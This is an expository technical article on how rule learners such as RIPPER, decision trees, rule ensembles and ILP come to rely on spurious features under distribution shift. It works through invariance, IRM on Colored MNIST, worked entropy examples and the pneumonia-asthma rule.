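# Spurious environment features in training data and the robustness of rule learners

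## Rule learners, environments and spurious features

A rule learner is a machine-learning algorithm that turns labelled examples into explicit logical conditions. From a table of patients, each marked "flu" or "not flu", it might return the rule that a patient with a fever and a cough has flu. People choose such algorithms because they can read the result and check it against what they know. But reading a rule does not reveal whether it will keep working. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, warn that the algorithms behind readable models are often vulnerable to spurious associations, in which a feature correlates with the label only because of where, when or how someone gathered the data. A rule that uses such a feature can fit the training data well and then fail on patients from another hospital.

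Researchers disagree about how to keep rule learners from relying on spurious features. Some trust short rules and human inspection, others compare data from several known sources, and still others use causal knowledge or try to infer hidden groups in the data. The newest proposal is to train a neural network to write rules, using synthetic tasks with misleading features deliberately added.

### Rules and the algorithms that build them

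The smallest part of a rule is a literal: a yes-or-no feature such as fever, or its negation, no fever. Literals joined by AND form a clause. Clauses joined by OR form a rule in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, gives this example:

(fever AND cough) OR (chills AND body aches) → flu

A patient who satisfies either clause gets the prediction "flu". A DNF can express any function from yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no label. Thresholds turn numbers into yes-or-no features, such as "glucose above the median". The rule that an algorithm returns for a given set of examples is called the induced rule, and it may differ from the process that produced the labels.

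Greedy covering builds a DNF one clause at a time. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, presented RIPPER, which improves on an earlier greedy covering algorithm. RIPPER randomly splits the examples, using two thirds to grow a clause and one third to prune it. It starts with an empty clause and repeatedly adds the condition that scores best, until the clause covers no negative examples in the growing set. It then removes conditions from the end of the clause for as long as this improves a score on the pruning set. Next, it deletes all the examples the finished clause covers and repeats the process on the rest. RIPPER stops adding clauses when no positive examples remain, or when further clauses make the combined description of rules and data too long. It then drops or revises some of the clauses.

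Decision tree learners divide the examples instead of deleting them. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes an algorithm that picks the feature carrying the most information about the label, splits the examples by that feature's values, and repeats the step inside each part until every example there has the same label. Each path from the top of the tree to a "yes" leaf is a clause, so a tree over yes-or-no features can be written as a DNF. Many trees usually fit the same training set perfectly, and Quinlan prefers the simpler ones, arguing that they are more likely to capture real structure.

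Rule ensembles predict with a weighted sum of many rules instead of a single formula. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) grow many trees on random subsamples and turn every node below the root into a rule that joins the conditions leading to it, so a tree with five leaves yields eight rules. They then fit the weights with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Each rule is still readable. For example, one rule in their paper picks out people aged 18 to 33 who are single or living together unmarried and who rent their home, and membership in this group raises the odds of frequenting bars and night clubs.

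An inductive logic programming (ILP) system takes background knowledge and a set of positive and negative examples, and searches for a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, logically implies every positive example (completeness) and no negative example (consistency). On imperfect data, it looks for a hypothesis that implies as many positives and as few negatives as possible. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates the task with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice is a lego builder who enjoys lego, Bob is a lego builder who does not, and Claire and Dave are estate agents. The rule "a lego builder who enjoys lego is happy" covers only Alice. Unlike the table-based methods, ILP can also learn relations, such as an item being the last element of a list. However, completeness and consistency are judged only on the examples supplied,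 so a hypothesis can satisfy both while relying on a coincidence in how those examples were collected.

### Environments and shifts

An environment is a set of circumstances within which data follow one distribution, such as a hospital, a region, a year or a measuring instrument. An environment label records which environment an example came from, but many datasets lack these labels. Pooled data are examples from several environments mixed without environment labels. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, chooses the model with the lowest average error on the pooled data.

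In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use MNIST to illustrate how pooling data discards information. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, which was drawn from that collection, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike but discards the evidence about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

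A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on, or P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the features and Y is the label. The shift can be in the mix of inputs, P(X), in the label that goes with given inputs, P(Y | X), or in both. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that changes in P(X) dominate in images and text, while changes in P(Y | X) are common in tables, which they explain by saying that tables often leave out variables that matter. This is a problem for rule learners, which mostly work on tables.

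### Causal, spurious and irrelevant features

An invented flu dataset shows the difference. Each label is the diagnosis a doctor writes down, and doctors at hospitals A and B both use Phua's rule to make it. Half the patients at each hospital have flu.

Fever is a causal feature, because it belongs to the rule that produces the label. A respiratory-clinic stamp on the record is a spurious feature. Hospital A sends its flu patients to that clinic after diagnosis, so 90% of flu records and 10% of the others carry the stamp. Hospital B keeps flu patients on a general ward and uses the clinic mainly for asthma, so 30% of flu records and 70% of the others carry it. The stamp plays no part in producing the diagnosis, and its relation to the diagnosis depends on the hospital. An even patient number is an irrelevant feature, unrelated to flu at any hospital. A learner may pick it up by chance in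 a small sample, but more data from the same hospital will make it clear that the number doesn't predict flu, whereas more data from hospital A will only strengthen the evidence for using the stamp.

Whether a feature is a cause or an effect depends on the label. If the label were the infection itself, fever would be an effect of it and no longer a cause. Godon and colleagues therefore sort features into direct causes of the label, effects of the label, and variables with no direct link to it.

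Definitions of "spurious" vary somewhat. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In their standard example, most cows are photographed on green pasture and most camels in deserts, and a model trained on the photographs learns to classify the landscape. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) defines the term relative to an ideal dataset in which every combination of label and background is equally common. Robust features capture exactly the information needed to predict the label in that dataset. A representation contains spurious features if it carries further information that the robust features do not determine, such as the landscape.

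### Invariance

Write E for the environment and X_S for the features in some chosen set S. The set is invariant when

P(Y | X_S, E = e) is the same for every environment e.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) writes the condition as an independence, Y ⊥ E | X_S, which means that once X_S is known, the environment E gives no further information about the label Y. The stamp fails this condition because the probability of flu given a stamp is 0.9 at hospital A and 0.3 at hospital B. The four symptoms together pass because they determine the diagnosis in the same way at both hospitals.

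We can expect the relation between a label and its direct causes to stay the same across environments. Suppose the label is generated as Y = f(X_A, ε), where X_A is the set of all its direct causes and ε is random noise independent of them. A new environment may make the causes more or less common, but if f and the distribution of the noise stay the same, so does the distribution of Y given X_A, because those two determine it completely. The proof in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) is little more than this observation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) explain in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that the environment must not act on the label directly and that, in the basic setting, no hidden variable may influence both the label and its causes.

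The set must also contain all the direct causes. In the flu example, fever and cough alone are not an invariant set. Some patients without a cough count as having flu because they have chills and body aches, and if hospital B sees more of them, the probability of flu given "no cough" is higher there. So an induced rule with only one of two true clauses can behave differently from place to place, even if all its features are causal.

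Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which the better predictor is not the invariant one. A cause X₁ produces Y, Y produces an effect X₂, and the noise level differs between two environments. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on both variables gives weights of about 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect in one environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. The effect is the more useful predictor within either environment, and a learner can detect that its weight is unstable only by comparing the two.

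Researchers must judge whether real environments meet the conditions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues study nine candidate causes of national fertility rates, including infant mortality and GDP per capita, and use the continent as the environment. They have to assume that a continent affects fertility only through the other variables, and they call their choices debatable. Such data are attractive because differences between environments, as *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes them, mimic an outside intervention that nobody had to carry out.

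The inference from "invariant" back to "causal" is much weaker. If the environments are all alike, every set of features passes the invariance test, including sets that contain the stamp. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that even when environments vary, the full set of direct causes stays invariant when other features are added, provided none of them is a consequence of the label. Symptoms plus even patient numbers would pass. Algorithms that test for invariance can keep only the features common to every set that passes, but *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) attaches conditions to the claim that these shared features are true causes.

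Stable features outside the mechanism are harder to deal with. Suppose both hospitals prescribe an antiviral drug to every patient diagnosed with flu and to nobody else. The prescription predicts the diagnosis perfectly at both hospitals but does not cause it. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists hidden common causes, camera artefacts and annotation conventions as sources of the same problem. Such a feature is relevant but not causal, and it is not spurious on the available data, though the prescription would become spurious if a hospital ran out of the drug.

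### Three measurements of success

Papers in this field report three quantities that readers easily confuse.

Random-split accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data, cannot show that a model resists spurious features. If hospital A supplies 80% of the flu records, the rule "stamp → flu" is right on 78% of the pool, and a random split will give about the same figure however large the test set is. Zhou and colleagues write that models that do well on such tests are often "right for the wrong reasons".

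Shifted accuracy is accuracy after someone removes or reverses the spurious relation. The stamp rule scores 90% at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, and it would score 50% at a hospital that hands out stamps at random. Phua's rule would score the same at all three. A common variant is worst-group accuracy, the score on the group of examples the model handles worst, which in the animal photographs might be the cows on beaches. Shifted accuracy can show resistance if the test is designed carefully. The spurious relation has to differ between the training examples and the test examples. Adding what Phua calls a distractor, a feature that follows the label but is absent from the true rule, does not by itself change the relation. Everything else should stay fixed, since a drop could otherwise come from a different mix of symptoms. The accuracy itself matters as well as the drop, because a rule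 that predicts flu for everybody loses nothing under the shift but scores only 50% at every hospital in the example.

Rule recovery measures whether the induced rule is logically equivalent to the true one. This requires knowing the true rule, which in practice means using synthetic data. The usual unit is an episode, a small artificial task that *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) describes as a set of labelled examples plus a hidden DNF rule, which the model must work out from the examples alone. Phua tested a pretrained network, the Neural Rule Inducer, on 200 random rules per random seed, with ten seeds for each level of complexity. It recovered 99.5% of rules with one clause and one literal, but 24.0% of rules with four clauses of three literals each. Prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100%, so a wrong formula can agree with the right one on most examples.

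Recovery is the strictest of the three measurements. A rule equivalent to the true one cannot depend on a spurious feature, so recovery shows resistance if the examples contained a spurious feature that the learner could have used. Failure does not show that the learner used a spurious feature, because the induced rule may only have missed a clause. Phua's recovery test varies the number of clauses and literals but not the strength of a spurious feature, so its 24.0% measures how hard long formulas are to find.

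## How ordinary rule search comes to rely on a spurious feature

At each step, a greedy rule learner keeps the condition that best separates the labels in the training examples. The score does not depend on where the correlation came from, so the learner will choose a clinic stamp over a fever if the stamp separates the labels better.

Decision trees commonly use information gain as the score, and Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, set it out for yes-or-no features. If a label is positive with probability p, the uncertainty about it is the entropy

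H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A split on a literal divides the examples into two parts. The gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their sizes. A greedy learner splits on the literal with the largest gain and never goes back to reconsider the choice.

### Colored MNIST as a one-literal problem

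Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST, in which the feature that best predicts the label in training is the wrong one to use. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 (label 0) from the digits 5–9 (label 1). They first flip the label of 25% of the images at random, so the digit agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

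Their models were neural networks that worked from pixels, but the design reduces to two literals, "the digit is 5 or higher" and "the image is red". If the two training environments are equally large, the literals match the label this often:

| Data | Digit literal | Colour literal |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Pooled training data | 75% | 85% |
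| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

The two labels are about equally common, so the entropy before any split is about 1 bit. On the pooled data, splitting on colour gains 1 − H(0.15) = 0.39 bits, and splitting on the digit gains 1 − H(0.25) = 0.19 bits. The search therefore returns "red → label 1", which is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test.

A learner that can use both literals still gives the same answers as one that uses only colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to the same two bits and work out the best predictor that ordinary training can find. The label is 1 for 94% of red images with a high digit and 65% of red images with a low digit. Both figures are above one half, so a tree that splits on colour and then on the digit predicts 1 in both red leaves, and the digit affects only its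 confidence. An exhaustive search over every formula in the two literals would also choose colour, because no other formula reaches 85% accuracy.

Training on one environment at a time doesn't help either. Colour's information gain is 0.28 bits in the first environment and 0.53 in the second, higher than the digit's in both. The only sign in the data that colour is unreliable is that its accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while the digit's stays at 75%. Pooling the environments hides this difference.

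The networks in the original experiment behaved much like the one-literal rule. With ordinary training, they reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. Because the label flips are random, no model's expected accuracy on fresh images from the training environments can exceed 85%. The extra 2.4 points presumably come from memorised images.

### Invariant risk minimization

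Arjovsky and colleagues designed the test to demonstrate a remedy, invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Searching for that directly is hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

sum over environments e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

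Here Φ is the model's output, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The number w only rescales the output. If scaling the output up or down a little would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty is positive. A predictor based on colour is always penalised in at least one environment, because the right confidence in "red" is 80% in one and 90% in the other. A predictor based on the digit can avoid the penalty, because the right confidence is 75% in both.

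With the IRM penalty, accuracy was 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test. A network that saw only greyscale images, and so could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%, and the best possible invariant model would score 75%. The penalty thus lowered accuracy in the training environments by about 17 points and raised it at test by about 50.

That comparison makes IRM look better than it should. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which nobody could do in practice, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. They also found a similar problem where the penalty makes things worse. In it, the digit matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. As the penalty's weight grows, IRM's predictor comes to rely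 on colour more than the ordinarily trained one does. When the correlation between colour and label is reversed, its squared loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor that uses only the digit. All three still give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ordinary training on another coloured version of MNIST, although a greyscale baseline solved the task. These results count against this particular penalty more than against the idea of comparing environments.

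### A spurious first split without label noise

The learner can choose a spurious literal for the first split even when all the labels are correct. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, no rule fits the data, so the learner also has to accept an imperfect one.

In a simple case, the label is Y = A AND B AND C, where A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, so one example in eight is positive. A spurious literal S is true for 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and has no other connection with A, B or C.

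The initial entropy is H(1/8) = 0.54 bits. If the learner splits on A, the half of the examples without A are all negative, and a quarter of the other half are positive. The average entropy drops to 0.41 bits, a gain of 0.14. If it splits on S, one fifth of the examples have S, and 56% of those are positive, compared with 1.6% of the rest. The average entropy drops to 0.29 bits, a gain of 0.25. The learner therefore puts S at the top of the tree, even though S adds no information beyond A, B and C.

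How harmful this is depends on what the learner does next. The table gives the accuracy of several rules in training and in an environment where S has reversed, so that it is true for 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives.

| Rule for predicting "yes" | Training | S reversed |
|---|---|---|
| S | 90% | 10% |
| S AND A | 95% | 55% |
| S AND A AND B | 97.5% | 77.5% |
| S AND A AND B AND C | 98.75% | 88.75% |
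| A AND B | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| A AND B AND C | 100% | 100% |

A learner that accepts only fully consistent rules, as an ILP system does on clean data, has to reject S. S alone covers some negatives and misses some positives, and even S AND A AND B AND C misses a tenth of the positives. If the examples include every combination of the four literals, only formulas equivalent to the true rule fit every example.

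A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure also ends up giving the same predictions whether S is true or false. S is at the root, but the learner then has to rebuild the test for A, B and C in both branches. A reader who sees S at the root might well worry for no reason.

Pruning can make that harmless S harmful. On the side without S, only one example in 64 is positive, and a learner that discards small improvements will replace the whole branch with a single "no". The remaining rule, S AND A AND B AND C, scores 98.75% in training. After the reversal it scores 88.75%, only slightly better than the 87.5% from answering "no" to everything, and the share of positives it finds falls from 90% to 10%.

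RIPPER runs a similar risk. It prunes a clause from the end, so S, which it would add first here, would be the last condition removed. With plenty of clean examples, it would probably repair the rule by adding a second clause for the positives without S, but it may stop before adding that clause if examples are few or labels are noisy.

A hard limit on rule size is worse, because a limit below three literals makes even an exhaustive search choose a rule that includes S. With one literal, the best rule is S. With two, S AND A scores 95%, while A AND B scores only 87.5%. With three, an exhaustive search finds the true rule, but a greedy search that has already added S ends with S AND A AND B.

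Penalising a rule's size works differently from capping it. The optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues describe minimise the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. In this example, such a tree never uses S. It is the true rule if the penalty per leaf is below 1/24, and a single "no" if the penalty is higher. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that ordinary training is especially useful when the learner can choose a model that makes no errors. A cap of two literals excludes that model, which bears on the argument that short rules are enough protection.

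Greedy search fails more severely on XOR, the rule that Y is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Neither literal alone changes the odds of a positive label, so each has zero gain and ranks below any feature with even a slight correlation. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves that a tree learner that picks the split with the largest immediate drop in errors will choose a noise feature over either true one, whereas a learner that looks two splits ahead recovers the rule. For parity, which extends XOR to more features, Babbar and colleagues prove that a greedy tree can stay near 50% accuracy where lookahead reaches almost 100%. More data is a poor substitute for lookahead. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) derives a lower bound on the error of greedy trees and their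 ensembles on XOR that applies until the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of features.

Real tabular data seldom resembles XOR. In earlier comparisons that Babbar and colleagues cite, optimal trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets. Lookahead also corrects only search errors, and choosing colour in Colored MNIST isn't a search error, because colour is the best rule for the pooled data.

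### Boosted rules under a shift

Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Discriminant Patterns*, tested a rule learner on this kind of problem. In their synthetic data, the label Y influences one group of features (the invariant features) directly and a second group (the variant features) only through a hidden variable. An intervention changes how that variable responds to Y, which changes the variant features' relation to the label but not the invariant features'. The learner was given both groups and the label, but not the hidden variable or any environment labels. Of its training examples, 90% came from before the intervention and 10% from after it, while the test set was split evenly between the two.

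Their learner uses boosting to build a weighted sum of rules, adding each new rule mainly to correct the errors that remain. It finds each rule by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial rules at each step instead of only one. It scores a rule that covers p positive and n negative examples by (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), which is roughly the share of covered examples that are positive. A rule can therefore score well despite some exceptions, and in the main experiments a rule could have at most two conditions. On 800 examples of the three-literal task above, the score would be about 0.75 for S AND A and 0.50 for A AND B, so this search would also rank the spurious pair higher.

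With enough boosting rounds, accuracy was high on data from the majority environment and low on data from the other. The authors list five rules from the ensemble, each with thresholds on two features. The first, for example, requires x7 ≤ −0.86 and x8 > −1.61. The table gives their true positive rates, meaning the share of positive examples that each rule covers:

| Features in the rule | Training | After the shift |
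|---|---|---|
| x7 and x8 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| x6 and x9 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| x8 and x9 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| x8 and x10 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| x6 and x10 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The invariant features are x1 to x5, and none of the five rules uses any of them.

The paper labels the last column "test", but the figures can't come from the 50/50 mix. A rule that covers 83% of the positives in a 90/10 mix must cover at least 46% of those in a 50/50 mix, even if it covers none from the intervened environment. Elsewhere the authors attribute the drop to data collected after the intervention, which fits the numbers. The collapse is real, but it occurs in the intervened environment, not across the whole test set.

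Scores averaged over a mixed test set look milder, but they can hide reliance on a spurious feature. A standard boosting classifier scored 52% on this synthetic task and 50% on the paper's version of Colored MNIST, about the same as guessing. A colour rule that is right 90% of the time on one half of a test set and 10% on the other would also average 50%.

Du and colleagues then varied how informative the two groups were. They measured the mutual information between features and label, which for a single literal is the same quantity as information gain, and took the ratio of the variant features' figure to the invariant features'. They ran the learner at ratios from 1 to 15 and found that accuracy on shifted data closely tracked the ratio. When the variant features were the more informative ones, the model was very likely to fail. (Their remedies steer the search away from such features with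 a partly known causal graph or with constructed groups.)

The finding agrees with the arithmetic above. For single literals the ratio is about 2.1 in Colored MNIST and 1.8 in the three-literal example, and in both the search starts with the spurious literal. But A, B and C together carry 0.54 bits, twice as much as S, so a ratio computed for the whole group would give no reason to expect the search to rely on S. A greedy learner never compares S with the whole group, and a learner limited to two conditions couldn't use all three literals even if it did.

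### When the spurious feature wins

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state a general condition. Write C for the core features, the ones a model ought to use, and S for the spurious ones. Then

- in training, Y is not independent of S given C;
- in deployment, Y is independent of S given C.

The spurious feature adds information about the label during training but none when the learned rule is used. Colour adds such information in the Colored MNIST training data, where 94% of red images with a high digit have label 1, compared with only 35% of green ones. The test environment goes further than removing this information, because it reverses the association between colour and label.

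In the three-literal example, S adds nothing once A, B and C are all known, but the learner has conditioned on nothing at the first split and, under a tight cap, never conditions on all three. For the condition to cover this example, the condition's C has to mean the causal literals that the rule already contains or still has room for. The rule fails when a spurious literal scores better than every causal one at some step, no later step removes it or makes it redundant, and its relation to the label changes in use.

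Tanaka and colleagues also provide a clear case with tabular features. Their model uses 59 summary features of a mathematical function to predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order alters many of the features but not the algorithms' behaviour. The model's R², the share of variation it explains, was 0.85 on the original test functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. Since the right answers did not change, the drop can only come from reliance on information that the algorithms ignore. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both sets. Choosing between the two models by their scores on the original functions would therefore select the one that does worse on the stretched functions.

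These examples all make the spurious feature the stronger predictor. Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019), in *Predicting with High Correlation Features*, assume the opposite, that the features likely to shift are only weakly correlated with the label. They reason that a dominant correlation holds across more of the examples and so is more likely to reflect the right answer. Their method suppresses weak correlations, and on their own coloured MNIST it reached about 97% on a recoloured test set where other methods fell close to chance. Information gain already favours strong correlations. In Kamath and colleagues' second problem, where the digit matches 90% of the time and colour at most 80%, a one-literal search would pick the digit, and its accuracy wouldn't fall when colour's correlation with the label flips. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, the same search would pick colour. Which assumption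 fits a given table depends on how people collected the data, and the pooled examples don't show that.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) treats as standard a case in which the core features determine the label perfectly and the spurious features do so imperfectly. Neural networks may still rely on the spurious features because they are easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) holds that networks favor the spurious feature early in training when it is both frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature, though the paper does not define "stronger".

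Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, separated the effects of simplicity and correlation by making the core and spurious features Boolean functions of adjustable difficulty. Simpler spurious features and higher correlations both delayed learning of the core feature. Training time changed little as the correlation rose to a threshold, then increased steeply. With unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. When data were limited, the delay lowered accuracy.

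LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a small network can come to rely on a spurious feature. The label is the noiseless XOR of two features, and a third, spurious feature agrees with the label on most examples. Early in training, the weight on the spurious feature grows exponentially and becomes much larger than the weights on the other two. Once the network fits most of the examples this way, they produce hardly any error signal to push it towards XOR. The trained network is almost always right where the spurious feature agrees with the label and almost always wrong where it doesn't. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

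The proof requires an extreme correlation, with a share of counterexamples that shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations and idealised analysis of a single neuron both suggest that a network can eventually learn XOR more strongly than the spurious feature, though it doesn't forget the spurious feature. Counterexamples can correct a network because training keeps adjusting every weight. A greedy tree never revises its first split, so any correction has to come from lower splits, where each branch has fewer examples to learn from.

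## The view that short, readable rules are protection enough

The simplest answer to spurious features is to keep rules short and have people read them. A short rule has few conditions, so it can pick up few of the peculiarities of one hospital, and if it still includes a spurious condition, a doctor can see it and remove it. This approach needs no environment labels or causal graph, so anyone with a table of data can try it.

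### Less room for coincidence

Brevity helps because there are fewer short rules than long ones. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 19,800 clauses of exactly two literals and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ of exactly ten. The probability that some clause with a true error rate above 10% fits all n training examples, so that a learner could return it, is at most the number of clauses times 0.9ⁿ. With two literals and 200 examples, this bound is about 1 in 70,000. With ten literals, reaching the same bound takes about 460 examples.

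The "true error rate" in this argument is the error rate on new examples from the same distribution. The argument therefore protects against the even patient number, which can match the diagnosis only by luck, but not against the clinic stamp, which does predict flu at hospital A.

Experiments on medical data give some support for keeping rules short. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) compared two systems that use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of rule sets and keeps the better ones. The existing system, EVOTER, evolves rules to fit the recorded labels. The new system, NeuroRule, first trains a small neural network and then evolves rules to match the network's answers. They ran each system twice, once optimizing for accuracy alone and once for both accuracy and fewer conditions. They trained on patients whose measurements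 lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and used the patients with extreme values for the shifted test.

The table gives accuracy for the 80% split, averaged over ten runs, first on unseen patients from the middle range and then on the extreme ones. EVOTER produced the rules.

| Dataset | Neural network | Long rules | Short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% → 75.9% | 94.4% → 89.2% | 95.3% → 92.2% |
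| Heart disease | 88.8% → 77.7% | 89.8% → 84.2% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% → 69.2% | 72.7% → 67.9% | 72.7% → 70.9% |

EVOTER's long rule sets had about 48 to 151 conditions and its short ones 3 to 11. On extreme patients, the short rules beat the long ones in all nine combinations of dataset and split, by 1.8 points on average, and beat the network in seven. Both exceptions came at the 95% split, where the network scored 98.7% on the extreme patients in the breast cancer dataset and the short rules scored 93.7%.

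However, brevity helped in only four of the nine combinations when the rules were evolved to imitate the network. Kodavanti and colleagues think the network smooths out noise in the labels before the rules are evolved. If so, there is less noise left for brevity to protect against, and that protection is probably most of what brevity offers in these experiments.

They go further and argue that concise rules are less likely to pick up spurious correlations. Their test can't show that, because it changed the range of the measurements but not how any feature relates to the label. A clinic stamp has no extreme values, since it is either present or absent at every hospital, but its relationship to the label changes between hospitals.

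### A theorem about simple features

A mathematical result by Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, seems to help the case for simplicity. They study an outcome of the form

outcome = f(u) + g(v) + noise,

where u is a simple feature and v a complex one, in the sense that the learner chooses f from a much smaller collection of functions than g. Let K be the largest factor by which any combination of u and v becomes more common after the shift, and K_v the same factor for v alone. The usual bound multiplies the whole training error by K. Theirs is roughly

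K · (r_f + r_g² + noise/n) + K_v · r_g,

where r_f and r_g are the errors to expect from learning each part with n examples. Because r_g appears squared in the first term, a large shift in the simple feature multiplies only small quantities. For example, take r_f = 0.001, r_g = 0.05, K = 10 and K_v = 1, and ignore the constants and the noise. The usual bound is 0.51 and the new one is 0.085.

The theorem requires the average outcome for given values of u and v to be the same before and after the shift. The true f and g must be among the functions the learner can choose. K and K_v must be finite in the basic version, though weaker measures of shift also work. The choices for g must also be rich enough to compensate for errors in f that arise because u and v are correlated.

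The flu example can meet these conditions, with u as the stamp and v as the four symptoms. Then f is zero, g is Phua's rule, and a learner free to use all four symptoms should give the stamp almost no weight. But a learner limited to two literals cannot express the true rule, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem supports using a model large enough to contain the true rule, which is nearly the opposite of limiting rule length.

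Colored MNIST does not meet the first condition, because the outcome for given features changes between training and test. A red image of a high digit nearly always has label 1 in training but only 25% of the time at test.

Simchowitz and colleagues ran their experiments on neural networks, not rule learners. They call a feature simpler if a network predicts it with less error when nothing shifts. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the background is simpler than the bird by this measure. Changing the proportion of water and land backgrounds hurt accuracy less than changing the proportion of the two kinds of bird. This result only compares the two shifts, and a network can do better under one than the other while still relying on the background.

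### When the spurious rule is the shorter one

The neural network research described earlier treats simplicity as a source of the problem, because spurious features are often easier to learn. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, add that for natural images it is still unclear exactly what makes a feature easy to learn.

Length is at least one clear measure of a rule's simplicity. At hospital A, the stamp is a one-literal rule with 90% accuracy, while Phua's rule needs four literals to reach 100%. A learner that subtracts more than 3.3 points of accuracy per literal will prefer the stamp to the full rule. In the earlier three-literal example, the penalty on leaves never selected the spurious literal, but positives were rare there, so the literal added only 2.5 points over answering "no" for everybody. Half of hospital A's patients have flu,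 so the stamp adds 40 points.

The boosted rules of Du and colleagues are the more relevant evidence, because the relation between features and label did change. Each rule was short and readable, with at most two conditions, but the rules' performance still collapsed after the shift.

A learner cannot find a safe rule length by trying several and keeping the one with the best validation score. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, validation data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Short rules give a reader fewer conditions to check, but someone still has to recognise the spurious one.

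### The pneumonia rule

The best-known case of a reader doing so comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A less accurate rule learner, trained on one of the project's datasets, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

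Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used a rule based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that kept their death rate low.

The team decided against the neural networks. It knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a network, such as removing the feature, but it couldn't tell what else the network had learned. It chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change the weight to zero or make it positive.

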